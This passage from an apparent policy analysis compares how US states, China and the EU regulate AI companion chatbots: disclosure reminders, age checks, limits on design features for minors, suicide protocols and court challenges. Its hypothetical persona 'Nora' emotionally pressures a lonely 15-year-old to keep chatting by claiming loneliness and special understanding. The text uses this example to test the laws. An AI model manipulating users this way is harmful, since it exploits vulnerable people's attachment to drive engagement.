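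This is a problem for laws such as New York's, which requires companion chatbots to repeat at least every three hours that they aren't human. In a February 2026 opinion paper in Trends in Cognitive Sciences, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that mandated reminders may do nothing for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, and could harm some of them.

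Their argument starts from studies in which users knew that their companions were artificial and formed strong attachments anyway. If attachment doesn't depend on mistaking a chatbot for a person, telling users what it is won't prevent it. They also suggest that reminders could make attachment stronger. Campos-Castillo explains in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or turn their school or workplace against them. People tend to feel closer to those they confide in, so a user who is reminded that no human is listening may confide more and become more attached.

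The other danger is that reminders could distress users. Users may draw comfort from a companion and also feel sad that it isn't a person. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad about venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". A reminder might bring that feeling back at a bad moment.

In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo's most serious worry is that an isolated user might think of suicide as a way to join a companion who can't be reached in this world. A young person who died by suicide had expressed a similar wish in a final message. This is a reason to word reminders very carefully, but one message isn't enough evidence that reminders would make such thoughts more likely.

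Laestadius and Campos-Castillo base all of this on related evidence. They did not run a trial of mandated reminders, and nobody else seems to have published one. They want research into how to word reminders, when to send them and when to withhold them, not an end to reminders altogether.

Their best-supported claim is that knowing a partner is an AI doesn't prevent attachment. Their claim that reminders would lead people to confide more is weaker, because in the experiments with German students and with "Sam", people wrote less when they thought their partner was a machine. But those were first conversations with strangers, and people who choose a companion app may be the ones who find a machine easier to talk to. Learning that a partner is an AI is also different from being reminded of it repeatedly.

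The constant banner in the sycophancy experiment comes closest to testing repetition. It didn't change how understood or cared for people felt, which is slight evidence against both the view that repetition weakens the bond and the view that it strengthens it. However, each person had only one conversation, the researchers didn't measure distress, and a fixed banner is easier to ignore than a message that interrupts a chat. The more specific warning about flattery did make people slightly less keen to return, which is almost the only sign in these experiments that a notice might reduce dependence.

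My guess from all this is that reminders do little for most users. They could still hurt a small number of vulnerable people, and a study that reported only averages could easily miss that harm.

### The right to know

A defender of disclosure can reply that people have a right to know what they are talking to, whether or not knowing changes what they do. Someone who discovers that a friend of six months is a program has a fair complaint, even if they would have written the same messages had they known. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) argues that this knowledge matters more as the cues that distinguish humans from AI disappear, and proposes that AI systems identify themselves whenever a user asks.

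The information may also affect choices that the experiments left out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr couldn't observe whether people would have declined to talk to the bot. Campos-Castillo points out that companion platforms don't have the confidentiality protections that therapists do, which a user might want to know when deciding what to confide.

Honouring this right has drawbacks. The bots in the 2019 game got less cooperation when people knew they were bots, and the COVID-19 chatbot corrected fewer false beliefs when it disclosed that it was an AI. Someone who believes in a right to know can accept those losses, because people are entitled to be wary of a machine even when it would do them good. The Chinese result is harder to accept, because the label made people worse at judging health advice, but that is a reason to improve the label rather than to keep the AI secret.

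The right to know that one is talking to an AI is a good reason for a clear notice at the start and an honest answer whenever someone asks. It is a much weaker reason for reminding adults every three hours of something they already know. Those reminders have to be justified by their effects, unless the user has lost track of what they are talking to, as a young child or a person with dementia might.

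## California's and New York's companion chatbot laws

American states, like the European Union, began by requiring notice that users are talking to a machine. By autumn 2026, California and New York had also restricted what a chatbot may say to a child, including when the child tries to leave the conversation.

### California's first two laws

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019, when legislators were mainly worried about fake accounts on social media. It bans using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity, but only if the person behind the bot means to deceive them about the content of a message in order to sell something or influence a vote. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable under the law. Using a bot that poses as human only to keep someone company doesn't break this law, because no sale or vote is involved.

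SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, fills that gap. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like replies and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts customer service and workplace bots, video game characters that can only discuss the game, and smart speakers that don't form relationships with users. In *Adam's Law* (2026), Eichen and Leong expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps, because it depends on what a system can do.

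California's law requires the company to give a clear notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. The European rule has the opposite default and requires the notice unless it is obvious that the chatbot is an AI. Nora, the persona in the Juniper example, needs a notice in Lisbon, but in California Juniper could argue that no reasonable person would download an app advertised as an AI companion and think she was human.

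SB 243 gives extra protection to users whom the company knows to be minors, so a company that never asks about age may have to protect very few minors. The company must tell these users that they are talking to an AI, and it must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for them or telling them to engage in sexual conduct.

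Whatever the user's age, a company may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the details. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish how many referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress or if a company gets better at noticing them.

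SB 243 also includes a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for the state. They can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum is useful because the harm from a missing notice is hard to measure in dollars.

Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, that same autumn. In his veto message, which a California Legislature analysis reproduces, he called the interactions the bill targeted "abhorrent" but objected that it would effectively ban children from using the technology. He promised to work on a new bill building on SB 243.

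### Adam's Law

Newsom signed the new bill, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that conversations with ChatGPT led to his suicide. The state Senate approved the final version by 39 votes to none, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text.

The law requires companies to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. A company that wants to treat some users as adults must therefore use age assurance, meaning any method of estimating or verifying a user's age.

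Eichen and Leong explain how the age checks would work. Another California law requires operating systems to ask for a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to tell apps whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or an adult. Chatbot apps will mostly rely on this signal, which is only as accurate as the age someone typed in. When the signal isn't enough to determine a user's age, as is often the case in a web browser, the company must meet the standard in California's 2024 social media law. Draft rules under that law accept facial analysis, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, but not the user's own statement. A 15-year-old who set up her own phone may therefore find it easier to pass as an adult in an app than on a website.

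A company that excludes children only has to check ages and publish how it does so, while a company that admits them must do much more from July 2027.

Before the company releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, it must assess the risk that children will suffer physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious invasions of privacy or unlawful discrimination. It must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds, and explain how it tested for them. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running other tests.

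Several default settings apply to every child, and only a parent who has linked an account can change them. The chatbot may not carry memories from one conversation into the next or send push notifications. A child can chat for at most one hour per session and two hours a day. Users aged 16 and 17 can reopen old conversations, as long as the company doesn't use those conversations to build a lasting profile.

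The company must also take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour, including discouraging a child from taking breaks, simulating romantic interest, and asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them. If a child appears to be in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the company must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

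Advertisers may not target a child using personal information from the chat or data about the child's activity on other services. They may use the child's age, rough location and device, and any interest in a product the child expresses during the current session. The company may not sell a child's personal information and may share it only for a few purposes, such as providing the service or protecting users.

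Independent auditors must check compliance by 2029 and every two years after that, but companies with annual revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. Many companion apps come from small companies, so the first audits may mostly cover general assistants from large ones.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. Families can also sue, but they must show actual harm. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to "serious emotional distress." Earlier drafts, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, would have allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, but both provisions were dropped.

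Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special rules for minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the replacements don't start until 1 July, which seems to leave a six-month gap. During that time, the general notice and the suicide protocol would still apply, but the three-hour reminders for minors would not.

### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul announces safeguards for AI companions operating in New York State* (2025) reports that companies must interrupt long conversations with notices and have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Governor Kathy Hochul presented the law partly as a response to teenagers who turn to chatbots for emotional support, according to WSHU (2025), but it has no special rules for minors. Pluribus News reported that legislators took the law's language from broader bills that would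 also have required parental permission and created liability for chatbots that promote self-harm.

The second law, S9051B, deals only with minors and restricts the product itself. State senator Kristen Gonzalez developed it with the attorney general's office and the campaign group Common Sense Media, according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*. Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. The bill text, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026), lists twelve categories of "unsafe" design features. The table pairs each with the closest rule in Adam's Law.

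| Features that New York bars for minors | Closest rule in Adam's Law |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has human emotions | No claims to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role as an authority figure | No simulated romance, and no claim to understand the child because of a special relationship |
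| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals, even if the user asks | No general rule |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No praise or flattery out of proportion to the context |
| Raising the user's emotions beyond a direct response to a prompt | No general rule |
| Using health or personal information that is more than twelve hours old or from an earlier session | Memory between conversations is off unless a parent turns it on |
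| Deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature | Periodic notices that it is an AI |
| Other features that simulate companionship or deceive minors, if the attorney general identifies them in regulations | No equivalent |
| Endorsing, promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | No encouragement of these |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoiding help | No discouraging a child from confiding in a suitable adult, and no encouragement to hide use |
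| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Time limits, and no discouraging breaks |
| Sexually explicit material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

California requires reasonable measures, so a company that tested and filtered its chatbot has a defence if the chatbot still gives a bad reply. New York makes it unlawful to provide the listed features at all. Parents in California can turn memory back on or extend the time limits, but parents in New York cannot waive the bans.

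New York's law can also cover more than companion apps. It applies to any generative AI system that people use in ordinary language and that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs", which describes ChatGPT and most other general assistants. The law exempts systems that a business uses internally. It also exempts systems offered only for customer service, or only for efficiency, research or technical help, if they can't respond on other topics. An assistant that helps with spreadsheets but can also discuss a break-up therefore doesn't qualify for the second exemption. This is the natural reading of the law, but Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) points out that no court or regulator has yet confirmed it.

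The bans also protect users whose age hasn't been checked, because a company may offer the listed features only to someone it has checked by an approved method and doesn't know to be a minor. Until the attorney general's rules are in force, the method must reasonably guard against cheating, and the company may accept a user's word that they are a minor but not that they are an adult. The company must offer at least two methods, including one that doesn't need government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check unless another law requires it to keep it.

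If a company uses an approved method of checking age and wrongly decides that a 15-year-old is an adult, it seems to comply with New York's law, because it doesn't know her age. The law thus requires companies to make a reasonable check, but doesn't hold them responsible for every mistake.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. She can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, repayment of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and of algorithms trained on it. Bot Mutiny reports that the original bill would have let injured users sue for punitive damages. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine weeks after its signing.

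### One goodbye under both states' laws

Suppose Juniper has launched in the United States and it is August 2027. Maya, who is 15 and has few friends, has been talking to Nora for 50 minutes. She writes that school was horrible and that she is going to bed. Nora replies that she gets lonely when Maya leaves and that nobody understands Maya the way she does. Nora then asks whether Maya has made up with her sister, whom Maya mentioned last week.

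SB 243 in its original form would have allowed all of this. Even a reminder wasn't due until the third hour.

If Maya lives in California and Juniper knows her age, almost every part of the reply is a problem under Adam's Law. Nora claims to have an emotion, claims a special understanding of Maya and discourages her from taking a break. Nora also remembers the quarrel with the sister, which she shouldn't unless a parent has turned memory on. Juniper could still argue that it took reasonable measures and that this was a rare failure, but that argument would be weak if the company's own tests had shown Nora doing this often. Maya's parents would probably have no case over one bad evening, because it is unlikely to have caused serious emotional distress.

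If Maya lives in New York, four things about Nora's reply could count as violations: it suggests human emotions, implies a personal relationship, makes an emotional appeal and uses personal information from an earlier session. The attorney general wouldn't need to prove that the reply harmed Maya or kept her online, which would be the hard part of a case under the EU's ban on manipulation. Juniper's best defence is probably that the law bans "design features", and one stray reply isn't a feature. The attorney general could answer that a feature counts as unsafe if it produces such a reply at any point in a conversation. The law doesn't specify whether this message would be one violation or four, so the maximum penalty could be $25,000 or $100,000.

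Suppose Nora instead says that she is sorry school was horrible, that she thinks Maya should tell a teacher, and that she hopes tomorrow is better. Most people would call this a decent reply, and California allows it. In New York, "sorry" and "hopes" arguably suggest human emotions, and advice that starts with "I think" is arguably a personal opinion. Juniper could avoid the risk with a colder reply, in which Nora says goodnight and adds that teachers can often help with problems at school.

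A goodbye from a lonely teenager can also be a warning sign. If Maya had talked about hurting herself the day before, Nora should take that into account. Adam's Law allows this because its limits on memory don't cover information needed to keep a child safe. New York's ban on using older information about a user's mental health has no such exception, and its ban on raising a user's emotions could discourage a company from having Nora ask Maya whether she is all right. The state's earlier law still requires a suicide protocol, and S9051B states that it doesn't override that law, so Juniper could argue that the protocol permits Nora to do both. But the legislature should still add an exception, because companies that fear a $25,000 penalty may have their chatbots say nothing.

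If Juniper had never checked ages, New York would apply the same bans to a 40-year-old widower, so Nora could not tell him that she missed him until he proved he was an adult.

### The twelve state laws

*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that states had passed by 1 September 2026, just before Adam's Law and S9051B. The laws in California, Hawaii and New York were in force by then. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington were due to take effect in 2027.

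All twelve require companies to disclose that users are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help. All but Rhode Island and New York, which had not yet enacted S9051B, also have extra protections for minors. These typically require reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for staying longer.

The definitions vary more. Most of the laws cover only chatbots that seem human and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation. Every state except Hawaii exempts business tools and other bots with narrow functions. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies have tried to get wording that exempts some of their key products.

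Some states add their own duties. Washington requires companies to prevent chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states require this only for minors. Oregon requires further intervention, based on clinical expertise, when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after getting a referral. Colorado restricts chatbots from presenting themselves not only as health professionals but also as lawyers or dietitians.

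Most of the laws protect minors only if the company knows, or has reason to know, their age. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate users' ages, though Georgia does so only in proportion to the risk that users will reach sexually explicit features. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules on 11 August 2026. Eichen and Leong think the draft rules would let companies use largely the same age checks in Colorado and California instead of building two systems.

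Connecticut has the most unusual test. A company may not offer a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the bot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside narrow exceptions. A company can defend itself under a reasonable-measures rule by pointing to its safeguards, but in Connecticut safeguards help only if they make the harmful interaction unforeseeable.

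That is hard to achieve with a language model, because a persistent user can get it to produce almost any kind of text, and testing can't rule out rare failures. If courts read "capable of" literally, hardly any companion chatbot could be lawful for minors in Connecticut. Courts might instead ask whether the harmful interaction was foreseeable in normal use, which would make the test much more like those in other states.

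More laws are likely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills across 37 states this year. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Forum, says in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that California's and New York's approaches could both become models for other states.

### Objections to the laws

Gluck also warns that several of New York's categories are broad or undefined, so it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", as Nora's kinder reply to Maya illustrates. The attorney general could reduce the problem by issuing regulations with examples of what is allowed, much as the European Commission did in its guidelines, but companies must comply from January whether or not she does.

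Critics also worry that children will lose useful tools. The Business Council of New York State complained in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier draft covered tutoring apps, accessibility tools and coding assistants, which do not pose the dangers of a companion. Supporters can reply that the law bans features, and that a tutor can teach algebra without flattering anyone or pretending to be a friend. This reply works for most of the twelve categories, but not for the ban on older personal information. A tutor that remembered from last week that a pupil has dyslexia would arguably break that ban. Adam's Law avoids this problem by letting a chatbot remember educational settings.

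Assemblymember Alex Bores, the New York bill's sponsor, defended it by citing deaths like Adam Raine's. "We cannot look New York parents in the eyes any longer" and say that the state isn't taking their children's safety seriously, he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Such deaths are a strong reason to ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm and secrecy, but a weaker reason to ban opinions, since a chatbot's opinion about a novel doesn't endanger anyone.

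A coalition of trade associations called SB 1119 too prescriptive, according to a California State Assembly analysis. TechNet, another industry group, said that it overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said that it would cost start-ups disproportionately. The final law addresses some of these objections by repealing SB 243's rules for minors and delaying audits for smaller companies, but start-ups still have to do the risk assessments.

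Age checks create a privacy problem for everyone, including adults who may have to scan their face or show ID before discussing something they have told nobody else. Both states limit how companies can use this information, and New York requires them to offer an alternative to ID or a way to stay anonymous. A company can avoid checks by giving everyone the child-safe version. This is realistic in California for a company that can accept the time limits and other defaults. In New York, it would prevent a general assistant from ever offering an adult an opinion, so most companies will probably check ages instead.

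Companies also object to having to follow a different law in each state. The laws do differ, but obeying one seldom means breaking another. For example, California allows but doesn't require a chatbot to remember things that it must ignore in New York. A company can therefore comply with both laws by following the stricter rule on each point. But if companies do this nationwide, one state's bad drafting could affect children across the country. On the other hand, the laws' different start dates may help researchers measure their effects.

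### Challenges in court

The US Constitution's First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech or force people to speak. Nobody seems to have challenged a companion chatbot law in court yet, but lawsuits over social media laws show what the arguments would be.

NetChoice, a technology trade group, sued New York on 13 November 2026 over a law that requires mental health warnings on social media. *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) argues that the state is forcing websites to act as its mouthpieces. NetChoice has brought a similar case in California, and a court has already blocked a comparable law in Colorado, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

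A notice that a chatbot is an AI should be easier to defend than these warnings, because American courts generally give states more leeway to require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about their products. Nobody disputes that Nora is an AI, whereas it is contested whether social media damages mental health. A reminder to take a break falls somewhere in between, since it is closer to advice than to a fact.

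Design limits raise a different problem, because they restrict what a chatbot can say. New York's ban on personal opinions looks especially vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, since it covers harmless opinions as well as manipulative ones. The state could reply that it is regulating a product's design and that software has no opinions of its own. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, although a federal judge declined to treat it as speech at an early stage of Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI. Even if the output isn't the company's speech, users could claim a right to receive it. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that minors have such rights when it struck down California's limits on selling them violent video games.

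The bans on encouraging suicide or secrecy are much more likely to survive a court challenge, because they are narrow and prevent serious harm. Both states' laws are severable, so a court could strike down the ban on opinions and leave the rest in place.

The duty to check ages could be challenged separately. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that NetChoice also sued in November to block New York's SAFE for Kids Act, a social media law. The chatbot law, S9051B, takes its approved age checks from that act. If NetChoice wins, the chatbot law could fall back on its own standard, but a ruling that age checks are unconstitutional would threaten that standard too.

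Recent court decisions have favoured the states. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age verification for pornographic websites, and in June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio on a law restricting minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, who oppose such laws, see this as age checks spreading beyond pornography. But states have a harder time defending restrictions on a general assistant than on a pornographic website, because adults and children use assistants for so much that is plainly lawful.

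### Federal bills and pre-emption

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one or override (pre-empt) them, but it has so far done neither. The GUARD Act, which senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification. That is stricter than the California and New York laws, which let children use chatbots with limits. A year later, ABC News still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. *Congress wrestles with AI development* by Bullis (2026) counts dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow.

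Republicans in Congress tried to block enforcement of state AI laws in 2025 and were trying again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws and to recommend a national framework, which should not override state laws on child safety.

The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at pre-emption since then. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it argues that neither a president nor a federal agency can erase these laws. It is right about the president, because an executive order can direct federal officials but can't repeal a state statute. Agencies can sometimes override state law, but only with power Congress has given them.

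A draft bill from June 2026 is a more serious threat because, if passed, it would be an act of Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote it together. It would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Its effect would depend largely on how courts interpreted "development". A limit on how long a child can chat would probably survive because it concerns the use of a finished product. California's requirement to assess risks before releasing a chatbot is closer to a rule about development, so companies would have a better chance of avoiding it.

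## China's rules on human-like AI services

China regulates companion chatbots nationally, and most of its rules protect adults as well as children. Five government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, coordinates enforcement. The law firm City-Yuwa has published a Japanese translation of all 32 articles, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

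### Which services the Measures cover

The Measures apply to AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication, and that offer the Chinese public sustained emotional interaction. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research tools are exempt unless they involve such interaction.

Nora, the persona in the Juniper example, clearly fits this definition. A general assistant is harder to classify. Someone might use one for spreadsheets and also talk to it about her divorce, and the Measures don't specify how often she would have to do so for the interaction to count as "sustained". Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that "emotional interaction" is too abstract. They would look for signs such as replies that draw on the user's history, or that go beyond the task to comfort the user or keep up a relationship.

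*China Is Worried About AI Companions* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) describes a more technical test proposed by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing. An interaction would count as emotional if it met two of three criteria: the system recognises emotions, the results affect its replies, and it has a "structured empathetic style". On its own, this test would cover a helpdesk bot that detects anger and softens its tone, so the word "sustained" is important for excluding such bots.

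Juniper could probably ignore the Measures as long as it stayed in Lisbon. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the Measures don't mention foreign providers, whereas China's 2023 generative AI regulation expressly covers them.

### What providers must do

Providers must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, not a person. After every two hours of continuous use, providers must also remind users to watch the time. Article 18 applies this reminder to everyone, although Latham & Watkins describe it as one for users who seem dependent.

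If a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, the provider must use a pop-up or something equally prominent to remind them that the content comes from an AI. The experiments on disclosure give little reason to think this will weaken the user's attachment. Other articles of the rules address dependence more directly. Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They also may not indulge users to the point where users become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

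When a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must respond with calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If the user clearly signals suicide or self-harm, or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it should have collected at registration. This contact could save a user's life, but it could also lead users to hide their feelings, since some people confide in chatbots because they expect privacy. The Measures make no exception for users whose guardian is causing the distress.

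Providers may not offer minors virtual relatives, virtual partners or other "virtual intimate relationships". Children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use any other human-like service. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors and move them to a minor mode, with options for time limits and regular reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. A provider could not offer Nora to fifteen-year-old Maya as a virtual girlfriend or aunt, but it is unclear whether a virtual best friend would count as an intimate relationship.

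For older users, providers must give guidance on healthy use, display risk warnings prominently and respond promptly to requests for help.

Article 19 may be the most useful rule in the Measures. When a user asks to leave, by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the service must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation to keep them there. If "goodnight" counts as such a request, Nora's plea about being alone in the dark would break this rule even if the user were 40. Under the EU's ban on manipulation, a regulator would have to show that the plea caused significant harm, but Article 19 doesn't require this.

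Users can copy and delete their conversations. Providers must protect these conversations with encryption or similar measures, and may not share them with third parties without consent unless the law provides otherwise. Providers also need separate consent to train models on conversations that contain sensitive personal information.

### Political content

Article 8 bans content that encourages suicide, but also content that incites subversion, spreads rumours, violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the official term for accounts of the past that challenge the Communist Party's version. Training data must also conform to socialist core values.

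China already imposed similar political restrictions on other generative AI. They matter more for companion chatbots, because people tell them things they tell nobody else. The same agency judges whether a chatbot manipulates lonely people and whether its political content is acceptable.

Another country could copy the right to leave without copying the political controls. The duty to watch for users in crisis is harder to separate from political control, because software that scans private conversations for signs of crisis could also scan them for dissent. Users can take little reassurance from the privacy rules, which make an exception for sharing conversations when the law provides for it.

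### Assessments, app stores and fines

A provider must assess the security of its service and send a report to the provincial internet regulator when it launches the service, adds human-like features or makes a major change through new technology. It must also do so when it has 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, or when the service could endanger national security or the public interest. The law firm Han Kun (2025) observed that "major change" and effects on national security were open to interpretation in the draft, and the final text doesn't define them either.

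The report must cover the provider's safeguards, training data and handling of users in crisis, as well as the number of users, their ages and the time they spend on the service. App stores must check that apps meet the assessment and filing requirements, and must refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. This makes the assessment close to a condition of entering the market, although the Measures don't require a regulator to approve the report first.

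The provider assesses itself, so the assessment is not an audit. A new service has no complaints or usage figures, so its first report can describe little more than plans and tests. A report made when the service reaches 100,000 monthly users could contain evidence about dependence, but the Measures don't require anyone to publish it. Provincial regulators review the reports in writing every year, and can order a new assessment or inspect a company that failed to do one properly. Providers must also file details of their algorithms under a 2022 regulation.

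In spring 2026, ten government departments issued separate rules on AI ethics review. According to Latham & Watkins, organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work, and certain high-risk projects that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health also need expert review. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) see this review as the foundation for China's rules on chatbots, virtual humans and robots.

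Where other laws set a penalty for a breach, those laws apply. Otherwise, regulators start with warnings and orders to fix the problem. If a company refuses to comply, or the case is serious, they can shut down the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the breach harms someone's life or health, the fine is 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (up to about $30,000).

The maximum fine is less than half a day's revenue from the companion app Xingye and its overseas version. Their maker reported $18.75 million in revenue from the two in the first nine months of 2025, according to a prospectus cited in Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026). Companies therefore have much more to fear from a shutdown than from a fine.

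### How the final text differs from the draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) published a draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments for about a month. The table lists the main changes.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any emotional interaction (Art. 2) | Sustained emotional interaction, with exemptions (Art. 2) |
| Political content | National security and honour, ethnic unity, illegal religion, rumours (Art. 7) | Adds subversion, extremism, historical nihilism and socialist core values (Art. 8) |
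| Users' state of mind | Assess emotions and dependence (Art. 11) | Identify safety risks that users face (Art. 13) |
| Suicide and self-harm | A human takes over the conversation and the provider contacts a guardian or emergency contact (Art. 11) | The provider intervenes and contacts them, but no human has to take over (Art. 13) |
| Minors | Companionship allowed with a guardian's consent (Art. 12) | No virtual relatives or partners; consent for other services under 14 (Art. 14) |
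| Older people | No imitating their relatives (Art. 13) | Guidance and warnings only (Art. 15) |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all conversation data (Art. 15) | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information (Art. 16) |
| AI pop-ups | At first use, at each new login and on signs of dependence (Art. 16) | On signs of dependence (Art. 18) |
| Long sessions | Reminder to pause (Art. 17) | Reminder to watch the time, every two hours (Art. 18) |
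| Leaving | Easy exit from "emotional companionship" (Art. 18) | Easy exit from every covered service (Art. 19) |
| Serious risks | Restrict a user at serious risk and report to the authorities (Art. 23) | Restrict or suspend a risky service and keep records (Art. 24) |
| Fines | None in the draft itself (Art. 29) | Up to 200,000 yuan (Art. 30) |

Singer and Sheehan had predicted that the regulator would soften the rule on training, because almost all Chinese AI companies train their models on users' conversations. They also cite the scholar Jeremy Daum, who objected to the human takeover because a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Dropping the duty to report users to the authorities is another improvement, since it makes confiding in a chatbot a little safer.

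The change for older people is harder to judge. The draft would have protected them from a chatbot that poses as a grandson and asks for money, but it would also have stopped a widow from choosing to talk to a simulation of her husband.

### Why regulators turned to dependence

China already treated screen time as a public problem. Singer and Sheehan, who work at the think tank Carnegie Endowment and draw on Chinese-language sources, note that the country limited minors' video gaming and required mobile internet providers to offer a minor mode. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI called for measures against addiction but gave no details.

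Deaths in the United States then made the danger look more serious. Chinese policy discussions often cited the lawsuit that a Florida mother brought against Character.AI after her son's suicide. Singer and Sheehan knew of no case in China that was as widely publicized, but Dong and Wang cite Chinese media reports from June 2025 that chat apps had induced a 10-year-old girl to cut her wrist. In September 2025, a Chinese standards body listed addiction to human-like AI among the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, and the draft Measures followed three months later.

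Supporters also point to a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that over 60 per cent had used AI, and that more than 20 per cent said they wanted to chat only with AI. This doesn't show that AI made them withdraw from people, because children who already found people difficult may have been the keenest on chatbots.

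In its explanation, the regulator praises the technology's potential in child care and companionship for older people, and lists the risks as harm to minors, threats to life and health, information security and ethics (Cheng, *告别“赛博恋人”？*, 2026). Some users suspect another motive. A 22-year-old designer in ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) thinks the government bans any app that absorbs women too much for them to have children. Birth rates are not among the regulator's stated reasons, and the article offers no evidence for the designer's suspicion.

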